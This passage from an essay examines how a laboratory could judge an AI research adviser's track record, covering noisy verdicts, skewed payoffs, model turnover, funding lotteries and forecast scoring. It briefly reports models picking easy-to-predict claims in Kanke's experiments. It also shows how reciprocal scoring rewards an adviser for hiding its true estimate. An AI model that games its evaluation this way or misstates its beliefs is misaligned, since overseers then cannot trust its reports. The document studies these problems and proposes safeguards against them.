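After ten years this comes to 20 × [10 − 15 × (1 − e^(−10/15))], or about 54 judged calls. The adviser has made 200 calls, so about 146 are still open.

The 54 resolved calls are a biased sample of the 200 because calls about quick directions are more likely to have resolved. Suppose half of the calls concern quick directions, with an average wait of 5 years, and half concern slow ones, with an average wait of 25. After ten years, about 57 quick calls and 18 slow ones will have resolved. If the adviser is right about 70 percent of the quick directions and 50 percent of the slow ones, its true success rate is 60 percent, but its rate among the resolved calls will be about 65 percent. If it were better at slow directions, the resolved calls would understate its success rate.

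Success and failure can also take different amounts of time to become clear. A vaccine that works gets a licence on a particular day, while an unproductive research direction can continue for years without anyone declaring it a failure. Statisticians have methods for incomplete records, but the simplest assume that how long a verdict takes is unrelated to whether the recommendation was right.

### Calls that succeed or fail together

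Five recommendations about bacteriophages aren't five independent pieces of evidence, because several could fail together if regulators refused to approve living viruses as medicines.

The standard adjustment is the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys. With m calls per field, and recorded results that correlate at ρ within a field, the required number of calls grows by a factor of:

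1 + (m − 1)ρ

With five calls per field and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2. The correlation must be measured between the recorded results. If the true outcomes correlated at 0.3 but the verdicts erred independently, the noise would reduce the correlation between recorded results to about 0.05 and the factor to about 1.2. But verdicts on one field often come from the same few experts, so their errors are probably correlated too.

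The effect can be large. Miller found that in DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, treating the questions as independent made the uncertainty in a model's score look about a third of its actual size. That is a design effect of about 9, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions.

Adding the assumptions one at a time shows how long the laboratory would have to wait.

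| Assumption added | Resolved calls needed | Years at 20 calls a year |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser is right 60% of the time | 153 | 8 |
| Verdicts are right 70% of the time | 964 | 48 |
| Calls take 15 years on average to resolve | 964 | 63 |
| Five calls per field, correlated at 0.3 | 2,121 | 121 |

The last row would require calls in more than 400 fields, but most laboratories work in only a handful. If the number of fields is fixed, each extra call adds less than the one before, and the record can never be equivalent to more independent calls than the number of fields divided by ρ. With four fields and a correlation ρ of 0.3, a million calls would be equivalent to only about 13 independent ones.

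The usual significance tests are also less reliable when there are few fields. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites a common minimum of about 50 groups for clustered standard errors. With 11 to 20 groups, it puts the real false-alarm rate of a 5 percent test at 8 to 12 percent.

### When a few directions hold most of the value

The example counts every correct recommendation equally, but one successful direction may be worth more than a hundred others combined, so a director would care most about whether the adviser can find it.

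Suppose 1 percent of ordinary directions lead to a breakthrough, and 2 percent of the adviser's recommendations do. Showing this difference with the same significance and power would take about 1,800 directions in each group. The laboratory would expect about 36 breakthroughs among the recommended directions and 18 among the ordinary ones. It would have to pay for all 3,600 directions or find other people pursuing them.

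A looser definition of success would reduce the number of recommendations needed. Grens reports in *The Invention Return on NIH Investments* that a little more than 8 percent of NIH grants between 1980 and 2007 led directly to patents. If a patent counted as success, distinguishing an adviser with a 16 percent success rate from one with an 8 percent rate would take only about 200 grants per adviser. But most patents earn little, so counting them leaves out most of what matters.

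*Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation* (Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies, 2000) measures how unevenly these rewards are distributed, using royalties, patent owners' own estimates of value, company values and drug profits. *An FWCI decomposition of Science Foundation Ireland funding* (Ó Colgáin, 2026) compares citations of papers from Irish research grants with those of similar papers. The share for the grant papers in the table below is calculated from Ó Colgáin's fitted curve, which leaves out the least cited 8.8 percent.

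| What was measured | Cases | Share of the total in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Royalties from inventions at six US universities, 1991–1994 | 350 to 466 a year | 91.5–93% |
| Value of German patents kept to full term | 772 | 88% |
| Royalties from Harvard inventions | 118 | 84% |
| Gains on venture capital investments, two samples | 383 and 670 | 62% and 59% |
| Profits from new drugs, 1970s and early 1980s | 98 and 66 | 55% and 48% |
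| Citation impact of papers from Irish grants | 3,243 | About 36% |

Citations are much less skewed than money in these data, so an evaluator who counts citations may underestimate how much depends on a few successes. Some collections of papers are more uneven. *The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review* (2025) reports that ten papers, 18 percent of those at a 2017 computer architecture conference, received 75 percent of the citations. The German figure could also understate the skew, because it covers only patents that their owners thought worth renewing until they expired.

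The skew comes partly from differences among the successes. In earlier data that Scherer and colleagues used, corporate research projects had a 57 percent chance of technical success, then a 65 percent chance of reaching the market, and then a 74 percent chance of an adequate return, so about 27 percent passed all three stages. When Scherer and colleagues simulated projects with equal potential profits and varying chances at each stage, the top tenth earned only 24 percent of the total. The much higher shares in the real data suggest that successes differ greatly in size, which a hit rate ignores.

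Venture capital shows how misleading a hit rate can be. Evans's *In praise of failure* describes just over 7,000 investments made between 1985 and 2014. About half lost money, while 6 percent returned at least ten times the amount invested and produced 60 percent of all returns. The best funds had more losing investments than the others. These are an investor's own figures and concern companies rather than research, but a research adviser that recommends long shots could show the same pattern.

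Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, conclude that many failures should not count against a technology programme and that its few big successes deserve more weight. That seems right for judging value, but it makes a track record much harder to interpret. They add that much of the variation remains even when averaged over a large number of projects. An adviser with one huge success in 100 recommended directions may have had exceptional insight or just one lucky pick.

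The more the total value is concentrated in a few research directions, the more directions a track record needs. One example is a lognormal curve, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve, with the top tenth of directions holding 88 percent of the total. Estimating the average value to within 10 percent (one standard error) would then take about 42,000 directions. About 140 would be enough for citation impact as skewed as that of the Irish papers.

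The tail may be even heavier, so heavy that the average never settles however many cases one collects. This happens in a power law with an exponent below 1. *Economic returns of research* calculates that with an exponent of two thirds, the largest discovery would typically account for about a fifth of all the value ever created. *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (2007) reports an exponent of about two thirds for the drug data, but Scherer and colleagues found 1.22 and 1.36 when they fitted only the most profitable drugs. *Nurturing Breakthroughs* also reports that about 800 high-value patents fitted a lognormal curve better than a power law. The average of a lognormal distribution does settle eventually, but only over far more cases than a laboratory's record would contain.

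Early results can understate the skew. Scherer and colleagues tracked hypothetical investments of $1,000 in each of 110 technology companies that went public between 1983 and 1986. By the end of 1995 the investments were worth $534,580, and three companies accounted for 39 percent of that. Among the 53 companies they tracked throughout, values were much less unequal in 1987 than in 1995, and the ranking changed often in between. The portfolio did slightly better than the NASDAQ index, but the difference was not statistically significant. So even 110 choices with clear prices, followed for about a decade, were not enough to show whether the selection was better than the market.

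### Models that retire before their calls resolve

A human adviser could still be working when some of their early recommendations prove right or wrong, but an AI model is much less likely to be in use by then.

Epoch AI tracks which language model has the highest score on its Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023, and no later model has led for 100 days. Seventeen models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. The adviser in the example would make fewer than three recommendations in seven weeks.

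A laboratory may keep using a model for a year or more after it loses the lead, and some changes at the top are within the index's margin of error. But even if a model stayed in use for a full year and made all 20 calls, the expected number resolved by the end of the year would be about 0.7. Nobody will be using the model by the time most of its calls are resolved.

One reply is that a successor may inherit its predecessor's judgment, especially if the same developer trained both in similar ways. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reports that leading models now replace each other by smaller margins as well as more often. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about two points every seven weeks. Trehan and Chopra also found that models share some preferences.

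This is a reasonable argument for using some of the old evidence, but the changes add up. Suppose each replacement moves the success rate up or down at random, typically by five percentage points. Then even if the laboratory knew the old model's success rate exactly, it could estimate the new model's rate no more precisely than it could from 96 of the new model's own calls. After ten replacements, the equivalent would be about ten calls. A laboratory that switched models once a year would make those ten replacements before the average call had resolved.

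The old record doesn't set a minimum for the new model, because changes aren't always improvements. A higher general score doesn't guarantee better advice about research directions, just as Claude Opus 5's skill at designing experiments did not carry over to *TASTE*. Developers can also change a model's preferences unintentionally, for instance by training it to give answers that users like.

The laboratory could keep consulting the old model if its developer still offered access. That model would have a better-documented track record, but it would know nothing about recent research unless someone gave it that research.

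### What thousands of calls would cure

An AI system can make thousands of recommendations in a day at little cost, which gives it a large advantage over a human adviser. Suppose it made 5,000 at once about directions that laboratories around the world were already considering. With an average wait of 15 years, 964 of them would resolve in just over three years. That would be enough to make up for the noisy verdicts in the example, and some laboratories might still be using the model by then.

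But those 964 would be the fastest fifth, and they would also have to come from many fields. If calls within a field had a correlation of 0.3, getting the equivalent of 964 independent calls would take at least 290 fields, however many calls the system made in each. Experts would also have to grade all the outcomes, and their time is much more expensive than the model's.

Asking about the same choice repeatedly does not help much either. Miller warns against treating several answers to one question as independent. Averaging them reduces the effect of the model's own inconsistency. In his example, four answers per question halve the variance of the score, but no number of answers can remove more than two thirds of it. The remaining third comes from which questions the tester picked.

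| Problem | What more calls would do |
|---|---|
| Luck in a small sample | Cure it |
| Random errors in verdicts | Cure it, if there are enough calls |
| Verdicts that share the adviser's bias | Make the wrong answer look more certain |
| Long waits | Bring more early verdicts, mostly about quick directions |
| Calls that share a field's fate | Help only if they cover new fields |
| Rare large successes | Help, but only if people pursue thousands of directions |
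| Rejected directions that nobody pursued | Nothing |
| Replacement of the model | Help only if enough calls resolve while the model is in use |

### Reading a short record

A director can't wait 121 years, and doesn't have to treat a short record as worthless. Bayes' rule gives a way to adjust an earlier opinion by the right amount:

odds after the record = odds before the record × likelihood ratio

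The likelihood ratio is the probability of the record if the adviser is skilled, divided by its probability if the adviser is guessing. If a skilled adviser is right 60 percent of the time and a guesser 50 percent, each success multiplies the odds that the adviser is skilled by 0.60 / 0.50, or 1.2, and each failure multiplies them by 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.8.

Suppose 20 calls have resolved and 14 were right. The likelihood ratio for skill over guessing is 1.2¹⁴ × 0.8⁶, or about 3.4. If the director initially put the probability of skill at 50 percent, it rises to 77 percent. If the director started at 20 percent, it rises to 46 percent.

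These figures assume perfect verdicts and independent calls. If verdicts are right 70 percent of the time, a judged success multiplies the odds by only 1.08 and a judged failure by 0.92. Calls in the same field may not be independent, and a rough way to correct for this is to count the 20 calls as about nine (20 / 2.2) with the same success rate.

| How the director reads 14 right out of 20 | Likelihood ratio | Probability of skill, starting from 50% | Probability of skill, starting from 20% |
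|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect verdicts, independent calls | 3.4 | 77% | 46% |
| Verdicts right 70% of the time | 1.8 | 64% | 31% |
| The same, with five calls per field correlated at 0.3 | 1.3 | 57% | 25% |

On the more realistic assumptions in the last row, this record should hardly change the director's mind, even though a guesser would get 14 or more right only about 6 percent of the time. The director's starting opinion then matters more than the record, so the director should write that opinion down, with reasons, before any calls resolve. Test results such as those from *TASTE* could inform the opinion.

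An adviser could have any success rate, so classifying advisers as either "skilled" or "guessing" is a simplification. A director can also express the starting opinion as a number of imaginary past calls. Someone who strongly suspects that the adviser is close to guessing might start with 50 right out of 100. Adding the adviser's record of 14 out of 20 gives 64 out of 120, so the estimated success rate is 53 percent rather than the record's 70 percent. This estimate again assumes that the verdicts are correct and the calls are independent.

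An estimate of 53 percent can still be useful. If the director can't choose between bacteriophages and the compounds, she loses nothing by following the adviser and has a slightly better chance of being right than if she tossed a coin. Breaking a tie doesn't require the 153 or more calls a laboratory needs to show that an adviser has skill. The laboratory would need better evidence before letting the adviser overrule a director who had good reasons for preferring the compounds.

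## Study designs that could make an adviser's record more informative

A laboratory can learn more from each of an adviser's judgments if it changes how it allocates funding, what it counts as an early result, or what it asks the adviser to write down. None of these changes fixes every flaw in the record, and some introduce new ones.

### Choosing some projects at random

The most direct way to fill in missing outcomes is to fund some projects that nobody recommended. Suppose a funder randomly splits 600 proposals into three lists of 200. An AI system picks 40 from the first list, a panel picks 40 from the second, and a computer draws 40 at random from the third. All 120 projects get similar budgets. Years later, graders who don't know how each project was chosen assess the results.

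The AI system's advice was better than chance if the projects it picked do better than those picked at random, and better than the panel's if they also outperform the panel's picks. The random group shows how an average proposal would have done, which ordinary grant records cannot show. Ideally, the scientists wouldn't know who had picked their projects, because a group that could boast of its selection might attract better students.

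Most funding lotteries draw only from good proposals, because funders don't like giving money to weak ones. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, proposed this kind of partial lottery for the NIH. If there were money for 10 percent of applications, panels would choose the best 20 to 30 percent, and a computer would draw the winners from that pool. Their main aim was fairness. They argued that panels can weed out bad proposals but cannot rank the good ones, so the existing system is already close to a biased lottery. Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2018), in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, add that a lottery would help funders evaluate how they make decisions.

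A partial lottery can test an AI adviser without letting it influence which proposals get funded. Before the draw, the system scores every proposal in the pool, and the funder seals the scores. The scores don't affect the draw, so the winners are a random sample of the pool, across high and low scores. Once results arrive, evaluators can check whether the winners with high scores did better than those with low scores. They can test several AI systems and a human panel on the same grants.

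This test covers only proposals in the lottery pool, so if the panel has already rejected the most unusual ones, it reveals nothing about them unless the funder also draws a few from below the threshold. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) objects that a draw above a threshold can fund one proposal and leave out another that is clearly stronger. A funder could reduce this risk by drawing only among proposals whose scores are too close to separate.

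Better study designs would still need many cases and a long wait. Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, sketched a trial that would compare a lottery with panel decisions in a large British health research programme. The trial would need 264 funded projects to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations in the benefit to patients. If a fifth of applications succeeded, reaching that number would take 1,320 applications and more than seven years of funding rounds. The results would arrive in about year 17 at the earliest. Stafford and colleagues estimated that running such a trial would cost perhaps £1 million, not counting the grants, which the funder would have awarded anyway.

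A difference of 0.4 standard deviations is also a lot to expect. If scores and results follow bell curves, an adviser that picks the top fifth of proposals will beat a random draw by 1.4 times the correlation between its scores and the results, so it would need a correlation of about 0.29 to reach 0.4. Among strong NIH grants, panel scores correlated with citations at only about 0.09. An adviser no better than that would beat the draw by 0.13 standard deviations, which would take about 1,300 funded projects in each group to detect. Sealed scores are more efficient because they use the adviser's full range of scores, not just its top picks. With them, about 125 lottery winners would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.29, and about 1,300 in total would be enough to detect 0.09.

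### What funders' lotteries have found

New Zealand's Health Research Council began awarding some grants by partial lottery in 2013. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, by Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, used the lottery as a randomised experiment and followed 88 winners and losers for an average of 3.8 years. HERC, an Oxford research centre whose staff took part, describes the results as inconclusive on whether the money affected the researchers' later output. Although the experiment didn't test anyone's judgment, an evaluator of advice needs to know the effect of funding to distinguish a good research direction from one that did well because it was funded.

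The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, has used a partial lottery for its small grants since 2022. About 60 percent of applicants pass the quality threshold and enter the draw, according to the academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years was too short to assess the results of grants that can last two years.

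Applications rose from about 600 to more than 1,100 a round after the British Academy switched to partial randomisation. Thomas, Barnett and Emond, in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, found that the rise was disproportionately large among Asian and British Asian researchers. That may be welcome, but it would make a comparison of research funded before and after the switch unreliable, because the applicants are different. An evaluator should instead compare proposals from the same round.

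The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme gives small grants for risky research. A jury that doesn't know the applicants' names funds some proposals outright and puts others into a lottery. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) found that the citation results of the programme's projects varied more than those of the fund's standard grants, as one would expect of riskier work.

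They also report that the lottery favoured novelty. Among proposals in the lottery, applicants whose past work combined fields in more unusual ways were more likely to be funded, by 10.5 percentage points for each standard deviation. Applicants with more highly cited work were less likely to be funded, by 15.8 points. This is strange, because a lottery can remove a jury's penalty for novelty, but a fair draw should favour neither group. The pattern may be due to chance or to how proposals were classified in the data. Until someone explains it, it is weak evidence about what lotteries select.

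The evaluation estimates the programme's effect on research by comparing funded applicants with unfunded ones in general, not just lottery winners with lottery losers, so it loses much of the advantage of a lottery. Even the losers would not be a clean comparison group, because a third of the unfunded applicants surveyed had resubmitted the same idea to the programme or would do so, while 37 percent would drop it. Fang and Casadevall's plan has the same problem, since losers could enter another draw four months later.

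### AI systems in grant selection

Science|Business reports that the La Caixa Foundation in Spain used an AI system to screen out about a sixth of the applications to a biomedical call, with two human reviewers checking each rejection. This check protects applicants from obvious mistakes, but it only measures whether reviewers agree with the system. To learn whether the rejected projects would have failed, the foundation would have to fund a few of them at random.

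A programme at Imperial College London used an AI tool to find promising climate research close to commercial use. *AI enters the grant game, picking winners* describes how Joanna Sadler, a chemist in Edinburgh who engineers bacteria to turn disposable cutlery into acetone, received an unexpected email offering her £35,000. Awards like these would suit a randomised comparison, because they are small and the recipients haven't applied for them. The programme could give half of its awards to researchers the tool picks and half to researchers drawn at random from the same field, then compare the two groups after a few years.

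UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, is opening up data on up to 2,000 grant proposals so that researchers can study AI in peer review, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. One project it funds gives AI systems four roles, including rejecting weak proposals and acting as a third reviewer. KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat* says the team will use funded and unfunded applications to simulate panels and measure consistency, speed and workload. Those measurements are useful to a funder, but they don't show which proposals led to better research. No published trial seems to have compared the later results of proposals chosen by AI, by panels and at random.

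### Predicting the late outcome from early ones

Economists who study job training also have to wait years for the outcome they care about. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, shorten the wait by combining several early measures into a prediction of the late one. They first take older cases in which both are known, and estimate the average late outcome for each combination of early measures:

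index(S) = E[Y | S]

Here S stands for the early measures and Y for the late outcome. The full method also allows for background characteristics. Researchers then calculate the index for everyone in a new experiment. The difference between the two groups' average index values is the estimated long-term effect. In a Californian job-training experiment, employment over the first 18 months was enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years.

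The method needs a fair comparison between the groups and early measures that predict the late outcome in the same way in the old and new cases. The treatment must also affect the late outcome only through those early measures. For an AI adviser, this means that once an evaluator knows a project's early results, knowing who chose the project should not help to predict its eventual value.

An adviser that aims at early citations breaks this assumption. Suppose graders score projects from 0 to 100 after 20 years, and in old records every 10 extra citations in the first three years go with 2 extra points. Randomly drawn projects average 40 citations. The adviser learns to pick crowded topics, where many groups are looking for something to cite, and its projects average 90. The index predicts a gain of 10 points, but the projects are no better than the random ones, so the true gain is zero. Projects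 with 90 citations from this adviser would score lower on average than older projects with 90. Collecting more cases would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

An index based on early citations can also undervalue an adviser that recommends highly novel papers, because these papers tend to lag in citations for their first three years and do better later.

Adding other measures, such as whether an independent laboratory has repeated the main result, would make the index harder to game. The index would still depend on projects that someone chose to fund decades ago. Evaluators should therefore compare it with late outcomes as they arrive, separately for AI-chosen and other projects. If the AI-chosen projects keep doing worse than the index predicts, the early measures are missing something about how the system chooses.

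### Dated milestones

An adviser can also shorten the wait by breaking its call into claims that resolve at different times. For the bacteriophage plan, the AI system might write:

| Review after | Claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | The group has bacteriophages that kill at least 80 percent of the resistant samples from a named hospital | 85% |
| 3 years | The bacteriophages cure more infected mice than the best available antibiotic | 60% |
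| 10 years | A randomised trial shows a benefit for patients | 20% |

Such forecasts are commonly scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the first two claims come true and the third does not, the system scores (0.85 − 1)², (0.60 − 1)² and (0.20 − 0)², which average about 0.07. Answering 50 percent every time would score 0.25.

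The laboratory gets its first evidence after one year instead of ten or more. But the three claims concern one direction, so they provide less evidence than three independent predictions would. The laboratory also learns nothing about the rejected compounds unless the adviser writes claims for those too and somebody pays for a small trial.

A more basic objection is that a research direction can meet its milestones and still prove worthless, or miss them and later be vindicated. Bacteriophages might cure infected mice but never help a patient. A funder who had demanded a working vaccine within ten years would have abandoned messenger RNA in 2000, before researchers learned to prevent the inflammation it caused.

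The adviser can reduce this problem by stating how much each milestone's result would change its forecast. Suppose it gives the patient trial a 30 percent chance of success if the mouse experiment works and 5 percent if it fails. These figures fit the table, since 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5 = 20. A failure in mice would then be a good reason to stop, but even after a success the treatment would be more likely to fail than to work. If the adviser gave 20 percent in both cases, the mouse experiment would be irrelevant to the goal and should not be a milestone. The director can't check these probabilities from a single direction, but over many directions evaluators could see whether early successes predict late ones as strongly as the adviser claimed.

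Even a well-chosen milestone can fail to capture a project's value. About a fifth of the award holders in the Austrian evaluation reported that their original approach had not worked as planned, though Vingre puts the share at about a quarter in *Funding high-risk research*. Some of these projects still produced new methods or collaborations. Vingre calls this productive failure and says most monitoring systems overlook it. However, researchers have an interest in describing their failures this way. If an evaluator counts any unexpected benefit as a success, the adviser's calls can never fail, so evaluators should record unplanned results separately from the milestones.

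Advisers can also choose claims that are easy to predict, as some models did in Kanke's experiments. One remedy is to have another forecaster assess the same claims and credit the adviser only for doing better.

### Scoring forecasts against other forecasters

Some questions never resolve, such as what the compounds would have achieved if the laboratory had funded them. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock, 2021) proposed a way to reward careful forecasts on such questions. Two groups of skilled forecasters work separately, and each person tries to predict the other group's median forecast. Since neither group knows the other's arguments, the best strategy is usually to work out the true answer and assume the others will do the same. The organisers can score everyone as soon as both groups have finished.

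Reciprocal scoring rates forecasters on how closely they predict the forecasts of another skilled group (Karger et al., 2021). In one experiment, people scored this way were about as accurate as people scored on real outcomes. In another, skilled forecasters estimated how many Covid-19 deaths various policies would prevent, which nobody could observe directly. The method can therefore be used to score an adviser's forecasts before the outcome is known, including forecasts about research directions that were never pursued.

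The method works badly for an adviser that has information others lack. Suppose the AI system estimates a 70 percent chance that bacteriophages are the better choice, but expects the other group's median to be 40 percent. If it is right about the median, answering 40 percent brings no penalty and answering 70 percent brings a penalty of (0.70 − 0.40)², or 0.09, so the method rewards it for hiding its real estimate. Scoring by outcomes would reward an honest answer, because if the true chance is 70 percent, answering 70 percent gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, which is better than the 0.30 for answering 40 percent.

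Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting another group's judgments, so a forecaster who agreed with Wegener in 1912 would have scored best by predicting that geologists would reject him. The method is therefore a reasonable way to find out what well-informed people think, but a poor way to recognise an adviser whose judgment is better than theirs. Using AI systems for both groups would make this problem worse, because models share some preferences and could agree for that reason alone.

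A laboratory could ask an adviser for its own probability that a research direction will succeed and for its prediction of the experts' median probability. The laboratory can score the prediction immediately but has to wait for the outcome to score the adviser's own probability. An adviser that predicts the experts accurately and still disagrees with them has at least understood the view it rejects. Those disagreements are also the most useful cases to follow up, because cases where everyone agrees cannot show whether the adviser is better than the experts.

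### Judging the reasons

Experts can check an adviser's argument as soon as it arrives. The case for bacteriophage treatment might depend on three claims: that finding a virus to match a patient's infection has become cheap, that bacteria develop resistance slowly enough for treatment to work, and that regulators will allow a different mixture for each patient. A microbiologist can look up the studies behind the second claim, and a regulatory lawyer can assess the third. If a cited study doesn't support the adviser's claim, the laboratory has found a fault without waiting ten years.

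This approach also works for the rejected option, because experts can examine the case for the compounds in the same way. But it can't show how much weight each claim deserves or whether the argument omits something nobody has thought of, and judging both is a large part of research taste.

Experts may also mistake persuasive writing for sound reasoning. The Northwestern Innovation Institute found that proposals with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing were more likely to win NIH funding, and were also closer to ideas the NIH had already funded. Applicants who use AI may differ in other ways, so the association doesn't prove that the writing helped them win funding, but it is a reason to test expert graders before trusting them.

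To test graders, a laboratory could take arguments that specialists have checked thoroughly, change a crucial fact in half of them, and have an AI system make all of them equally fluent. Suppose the graders approve 80 percent of the sound arguments and 60 percent of the faulty ones. Their approval then raises the probability that an argument is sound from 50 percent to only 57 percent, because it multiplies the odds by 0.80 / 0.60, or 1.33. If checking each claim against its source cut their approval of faulty arguments to 20 percent, approval would raise the probability to 80 percent. Planted errors are probably easier to find than the subtle ones in a real argument, so these figures would be optimistic.

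The laboratory can also ask the system to make the strongest case it can for the compounds. If the graders find both cases equally convincing, they are responding to the system's skill at arguing.

AI advisers allow one further check that is hard to do with people, who would remember their first answer. The laboratory can change a single fact in the documents, for example by saying that finding a matching virus is expensive, and ask the question again in a new session. If the system first gave cheap matching as its main reason but still gives bacteriophages 70 percent after the change, that reason probably did not lead to the recommendation. Passing this check shows that the system used its stated reasons, though they could still be bad ones.

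### A format for the record

Most of these designs depend on information that the laboratory has to write down when it receives the advice. An entry for the bacteriophage call could look like this:

| Part of the entry | What the laboratory files |
|---|---|
| Number and date | Call 14, with the date |
| Question | Which direction should one new group pursue for six years? |
| Options | Bacteriophages, the compounds, and any others that the director or the system considered |
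| Recommendation | Bacteriophages, with a 70 percent chance of being the better choice |
| Meaning of "better" | The outcome that will decide it, and who will judge |
| Expected expert opinion | The system's prediction of the experts' median probability, 40 percent |
| Dated claims | The milestones and their probabilities, for the compounds as well |
| Reasons | The main claims, the evidence for each, and what would change the recommendation |
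| Model | The exact version, its instructions, the documents and tools it had, and every answer if the laboratory asked more than once |
| Decision | What the laboratory funded, with what budget, and whether it followed the system, the director or a random draw |
| Reviews | Fixed dates after 1, 3, 10 and 20 years, each with a verdict or the word "unresolved" |

The laboratory should number the calls in order and deposit each entry with an outside body, such as a university library, on the day it is made. A missing number would then show that someone had left out a call. The outside body should also keep the list of review dates, because the model will have been retired long before the last review and the director may have left too.

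Reviews should happen on the fixed dates even if there is no news. If people open the file only when a direction becomes famous, they will grade the successes and forget the rest. Each reviewer should add a verdict without deleting the earlier ones, since a later review may reverse them, as happened with lobotomy.
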